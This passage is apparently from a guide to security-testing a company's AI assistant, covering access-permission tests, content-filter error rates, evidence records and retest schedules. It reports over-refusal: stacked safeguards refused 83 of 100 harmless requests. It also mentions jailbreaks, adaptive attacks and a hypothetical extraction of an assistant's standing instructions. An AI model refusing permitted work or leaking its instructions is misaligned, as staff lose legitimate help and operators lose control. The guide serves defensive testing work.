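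When Yang counted referrals to a person as misses, the typical correlation between two AI judges was 0.43. At that correlation, two layers that each miss 5% would together miss about 2.3%, nine times the 0.25% expected from independent layers. The company's filter and main model are both language models, so it should expect a rate closer to 2.3% than to 0.25%. Yang used prepared examples without an adaptive attacker, and he warns that the results give no assurance against an attack aimed at what both layers miss.

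Improving one layer's score may not improve the whole system. In the same study, an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that three AI judges together had missed. Before buying a second filter, the company can run it on the attacks that got past the first.

The tester should also attack the assembled product. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six safeguards, attacks succeeded for 57% of harmful goals, compared with the 47% predicted from tests of the separate parts. With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. They used older models and unusually many safeguards, so the company's numbers would differ, but the separate tests revealed neither result.

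### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If 400 staff each send ten requests a day for 250 working days, the assistant receives a million requests a year. Assume 100 of them are harmful, and the filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones.

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 5,095 |

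Only about 2% of the blocks are correct (95 of roughly 5,095). The filter has met its requirement, making half as many wrongful blocks as the company allows, yet staff see about 20 wrongful blocks each working day. If the company suspended an account after every block, it would punish users for about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one.

The calculation assumes that the error rates from the test hold in daily use. The number of harmful requests is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, about 16% of blocks would be correct. The company can improve its estimate by having someone review a random sample of blocked requests. It should also review some that the filter let through, although harmful requests are so rare that a small sample will probably contain none.

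### The evidence record

SC Media recommends organising the results by control, so that an auditor can see what the tester covered. For this company, with invented results, two entries might look like this:

| | File permissions | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions** | Permission settings and assistant version on the test date | Filter settings, plus the model version returned with every answer |
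| **Trials** | 360 cells, each tried directly and through the assistant | 300 harmful prompts with separate goals, one answer each; 3,000 harmless prompts |
| **Failures** | One: contractors can read the payroll archive | Five missed threats, 14 wrongful blocks |
| **Control switched off** | The script detected the change | The model answered 240 of the 300 harmful prompts |
| **Finding** | Requirement not met | Both percentages met |
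| **Not covered** | Files that users upload | Languages other than English |

The record has to include the unit of each count. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out how often a single response was harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public developer documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

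A supplier's certificates can go in the record, but they are documentary evidence and cannot replace the company's own tests. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that passes its review based on certificates and some test prompts. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal all its standing instructions in a casual conversation.

### Repair and retest

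In the example, a contractor can read the payroll archive. The head of records disconnects payroll from the assistant that day, then traces the fault to the search index, which copied the archive's permissions two years ago and never updated them. Correcting only the contractor's access would make the failed cell pass but leave the fault in place, so the repair is to have the index check current permissions.

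The security manager searches the logs for contractors who received payroll files. The tester then reruns the failed cell, followed by all 360 cells, because a change to the index could affect any source. Payroll goes back online only when the tester agrees that the requirement is met.

The filter met its requirement, but the product manager will still want to fix the five misses. After the supplier adjusts the filter, the tester tries new prompts with the same goals and reruns the harmless set.

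### When to test again

The owners tell the tester about changes before they go live. The change determines which tests to repeat:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New data source, folder or search index | All cells for the affected sources, and sequences that copy from one source to another |
| New role or reorganised departments | All cells for the affected roles, and accounts of people who left or moved |
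| New tool, app or way to upload files | Tool permissions, and whether the filter runs on the new route |
| New model | Harmful and harmless prompts, long conversations and adaptive attacks |
| New filter version or cut-off | The same prompts, outages and adaptive attacks |
| Incident or newly published jailbreak | New prompts that use the same method, and a search of the logs |

Three more data sources, as in SC Media's example, would raise the number of cells from 360 to 540.

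Suppliers may change a model without telling anyone. Yang requested one version of a Claude model and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field naming the version that had answered. The assistant should log this field with every answer and alert the tester when it changes.

Scheduled tests catch changes that nobody reported. The right intervals depend on cost and risk, but a reasonable plan would be:

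- **Every day**, the script asks for one planted document in each sensitive source and sends one prompt per filter category.
- **Every week**, it runs all 360 access cells.
- **Every month**, it runs the stored harmful and harmless prompts and compares the results with the previous month's.
- **Every three months**, the tester writes new prompts, and skilled attackers try to get past the filter.
- **Every year**, an outside tester repeats the whole programme with different planted documents and prompts.

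### What a small firm should do first

A firm with 15 staff and no security team cannot run this whole programme. Its best first step is to disconnect any source the assistant doesn't need. If payroll is disconnected, for example, the assistant cannot leak payroll data through a search. With only the handbook and project files connected, and two roles instead of four, the access table shrinks from 72 cells to 12.

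Next, someone plants a document in each restricted folder and asks the assistant about it from an ordinary employee's account, then from an account that should have access. They then send one prompt for each filter category and ask the supplier what happens when the filter is down. All this should fit into a day. A short note of the date, versions and results is enough of a record.

The firm can then repeat the planted-document test every month and after each change to its files, staff or software. It probably cannot afford to hire skilled attackers, so it should assume that a determined person will get past the filter, and should keep the assistant away from anything it cannot risk leaking. If it can pay for one outside test, it would do better to test the access rules than the filter, because the table of rules is small enough for a tester to check every cell.
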